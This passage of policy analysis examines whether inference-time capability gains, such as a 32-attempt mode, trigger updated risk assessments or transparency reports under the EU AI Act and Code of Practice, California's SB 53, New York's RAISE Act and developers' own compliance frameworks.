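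The largest developers' flagship models are very likely above the EU's threshold already. The threshold therefore probably matters less to these developers than what they must do when a model the law already covers becomes more capable.

### The same model, with continuing duties

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers must count inference used to generate private training data toward a model's training compute, even for samples they discard, but not the inference they later spend on customers' requests, because the Act's total covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". They can also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models that score outputs, so a developer could probably train a better selector for the 32-attempt mode without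 increasing the total.

The Commission treats all development a provider does on a model after its main training run, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, neither the 32-attempt mode nor a version with months of extra post-training is a new model. OpenAI started from a similar premise with o3-pro.

Even if an improved model counts as the same model, EU law still requires the provider to keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously throughout the model's life. The European Commission says in its guidelines that this may involve more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Launching a much stronger mode could well be a key decision, but the guidelines do not give that example.

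A separate test applies only when another company modifies the model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidelines, that company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A start-up that built its own 32-attempt scaffold around someone else's model would use no training compute, so it would not become the provider of a new model.

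The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A transitional rule could delay enforcement for modes built on older models. If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout the model's lifecycle. A developer that added a mode to such a model in 2026 could argue that the 2027 deadline still applied because the mode didn't create a new model.

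### Inference compute in the EU Code of Practice

The most specific EU text on runtime improvements is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary commitments that providers can adopt to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to whole AI systems, but it states that a risk assessment should still consider foreseeable system designs and "the computing resources available at inference time".

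Signatories to the Code must run light evaluations, such as quick automated tests, at suitable points in a model's life. They can define those points by inference compute, time, training compute, development stage, user access or what the model has access to. These are only examples, so a signatory could choose time and training compute and leave out inference compute. It would have to describe and justify its choice in its safety framework.

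Signatories to the Code must update their Model Report, in which they explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". One of the Code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or an "increase in inference compute".

| What a signatory must do | When | Who receives it |
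|---|---|---|
| Run light tests at its chosen trigger points | Throughout the model's life | The AI Office, if it asks |
| Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report, if a deliberate change makes an update necessary | Before the change reaches the market | The AI Office, as in the next row |
| Give access to the updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company approving it; up to 15 business days later in some cases, with an interim report | The AI Office |
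| Update the reports on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | The AI Office |
| Publish a summary of the updated report | If and as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks; no fixed deadline | The public |

Under this text, a signatory cannot dismiss a capability gain from the 32-attempt mode just because it came from inference rather than training. In the full assessment, the signatory can reuse any parts of the earlier one that are still appropriate.

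The Code does not define a "material" change, so whether this mode requires an update is open to interpretation. The mode clearly raised scores on hard benchmarks, which supports an update. The developer could reply that the model's scores on dangerous tasks barely moved, or that the first assessment already allowed 32 attempts with an equally good selector. The second reply would be strong if the original report included those results.

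Whether the developer must finish the assessment before launch is also open to argument. That duty applies to "a deliberate change to a model", and a developer might say that it had changed only the product. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Code. Its examples of changes that can require an update include extra tools and extra inference compute, and the glossary counts versions with different tools as versions of the same model. The drafters also asked for the commitments to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Under the narrower reading, the developer would still have to update its report within a reasonable time, but customers could use the mode before the update.

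The longer deadline fits better when the improvement comes from outside the developer. Suppose customers build a scaffold that gets much better results from the model than the developer's testers did. The developer has made no deliberate change, but its earlier justification for accepting the risk may no longer hold. It would have to update the report within a reasonable time after learning of the scaffold.

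Under the Code, developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations are also grounds for an update. For example, a signatory that had based its cyber assessment on runs of 10 million tokens might have to reconsider it after AISI's findings on token budgets, even if the signatory had not changed its product.

The Code separately requires testers in the first assessment to try hard to elicit the model's capabilities, including by adapting test-time compute and scaffolding. Their tests must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve and the ways the developer expects people to use the model, including in products the developer is planning or considering. If the developer was already considering the 32-attempt mode when it released the model, the original tests should have covered a comparable set-up.

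The Code gives no inference budget for those attackers, so it doesn't settle whose spending counts, which is the question Brown's proposal raises. It is more specific about the outside groups that companies should protect their model weights from, describing them as teams of about ten professionals with a budget of up to €1 million. A similar budget for misuse would make it easier to judge whether a test had allowed enough attempts.

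A developer could supply part of the missing figure in its Model Report, which must state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The developer could write that its conclusion assumes no more than a certain number of attempts, agents or tokens per task. Exceeding that limit would then be explicit grounds for an update. But the Code does not require a numerical limit, and a company that wants flexibility has a reason to choose vaguer wording.

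Signatories must also decide again whether to keep offering the model. They may do so only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. If the mode made the risks unacceptable, the developer would have to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the mode, then reassess the risks.

A signatory that fully assessed a new mode and sent the results to the AI Office could still publish nothing if it judged that a public summary wasn't necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code also requires no public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The 32-attempt mode would probably not qualify, because the exemption allows only minor increases over the earlier model's benchmark scores that don't materially raise the risk.

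Independent researchers could fill some of the gap. Unless that exemption applies, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, which would avoid most refusals. Signatories set the criteria for choosing evaluators but generally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

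The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Signing the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

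As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on whether a mode that leaves the weights unchanged requires an updated Model Report. The Code's wording suggests that a material gain requires an update, but no regulator has publicly said how large a gain must be to count as material.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) focuses more on public disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the developer had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card can serve as the report.

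SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model with many possible uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, but it does not define "substantially modified".

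A developer could argue that the 32-attempt mode requires no new report, however much its scores rise, because it is a new way to use an existing model. The law identifies a frontier model by its training, and the kinds of modification it lists (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) change the weights.

The text also gives some support to the opposite reading. SB 53 defines an AI model broadly, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs. The selector and the software that runs the 32 attempts could be part of such a system. The legislature also used the phrase "substantially modified", which could cover changes other than retraining.

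The narrower reading seems somewhat more natural because the definition of a frontier model depends so heavily on training. But a developer can commit itself to the broader reading by stating in its framework that large gains from inference count as substantial modifications. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

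SB 53 does not list the tests that a developer must run on a modified model. It requires a summary of the assessments made under the developer's own framework. If that framework allows the developer to rely on the ordinary model's results for the new mode, a short explanation like the one in OpenAI's GPT-5 card might be enough. SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to avoid repeating old safety claims that the product's new capabilities had made false or misleading.

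The case for publishing a report is stronger for Google's Deep Think update of 12 February 2026 than for the 32-attempt mode, because the update ran on the new Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that model exceeded California's compute threshold and was new or substantially modified, the law required Google to publish a report by the day it deployed the model. Google published the model card a week after the update. It has not disclosed the training compute, and no public ruling appears to have settled whether Google met its duties. In the EU, Google could have given the AI Office a complete report on time without outsiders knowing.

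No California court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a change made only at inference can make a model "substantially modified". Until one does, large developers have considerable freedom to choose their own tests, as long as they publish and follow them.

### New York and Illinois

New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, New York will also require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer that adds the 32-attempt mode will therefore face much the same question in both states about whether the mode counts as a substantial modification. The amended law also provides for an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which could give developers a clearer answer, but nobody has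 yet ruled on the question.

For any reporting duty under Illinois's SB 315, it would also matter whether the model itself changed or only the way a product runs it.

### The compliance frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

What these laws require depends largely on documents that developers write themselves. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI reviewer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate frameworks to meet their duties under SB 53 and the EU rules, while Google does not appear to have done so. The reviewer considers separate frameworks unnecessary.

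A company's clearest rule on runtime improvements may be in its voluntary document. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework explicitly covers new features introduced without further training, while its Frontier Governance Framework mentions only post-training in its example of a capability change. The matching example in the EU Code also names additional tools and an increase in inference compute.

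This omission doesn't release OpenAI from the Code, whose signatories accept the broader wording. California, however, legally requires the company to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53. If that is only the Frontier Governance Framework, breaking the more explicit rule in the Preparedness Framework might have no direct legal consequence. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the attorney general could argue that the two form a single framework.

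OpenAI's six-monthly review is also slightly looser than the Code's. The Code lets a signatory skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources "have not changed", while OpenAI can skip it if capabilities have not materially changed. A series of small scaffold improvements could therefore require no update under OpenAI's wording, though the Code would require one unless another exception applied.

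Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its document for California's SB 53, is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how Anthropic decides when a model has been substantially modified. If Anthropic added a stronger effort level to a Claude model already on sale, that explanation would matter more in California than the voluntary policy's cycle of Risk Reports.

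Google appears to use one framework, which makes its wording more important. Version 3.1's condition for a further full assessment is close to the Code's test for updating a Model Report. If Google relies on the same text for SB 53, a decision that a new mode doesn't meet this condition is also a decision about Google's legal duties, which the attorney general could challenge.
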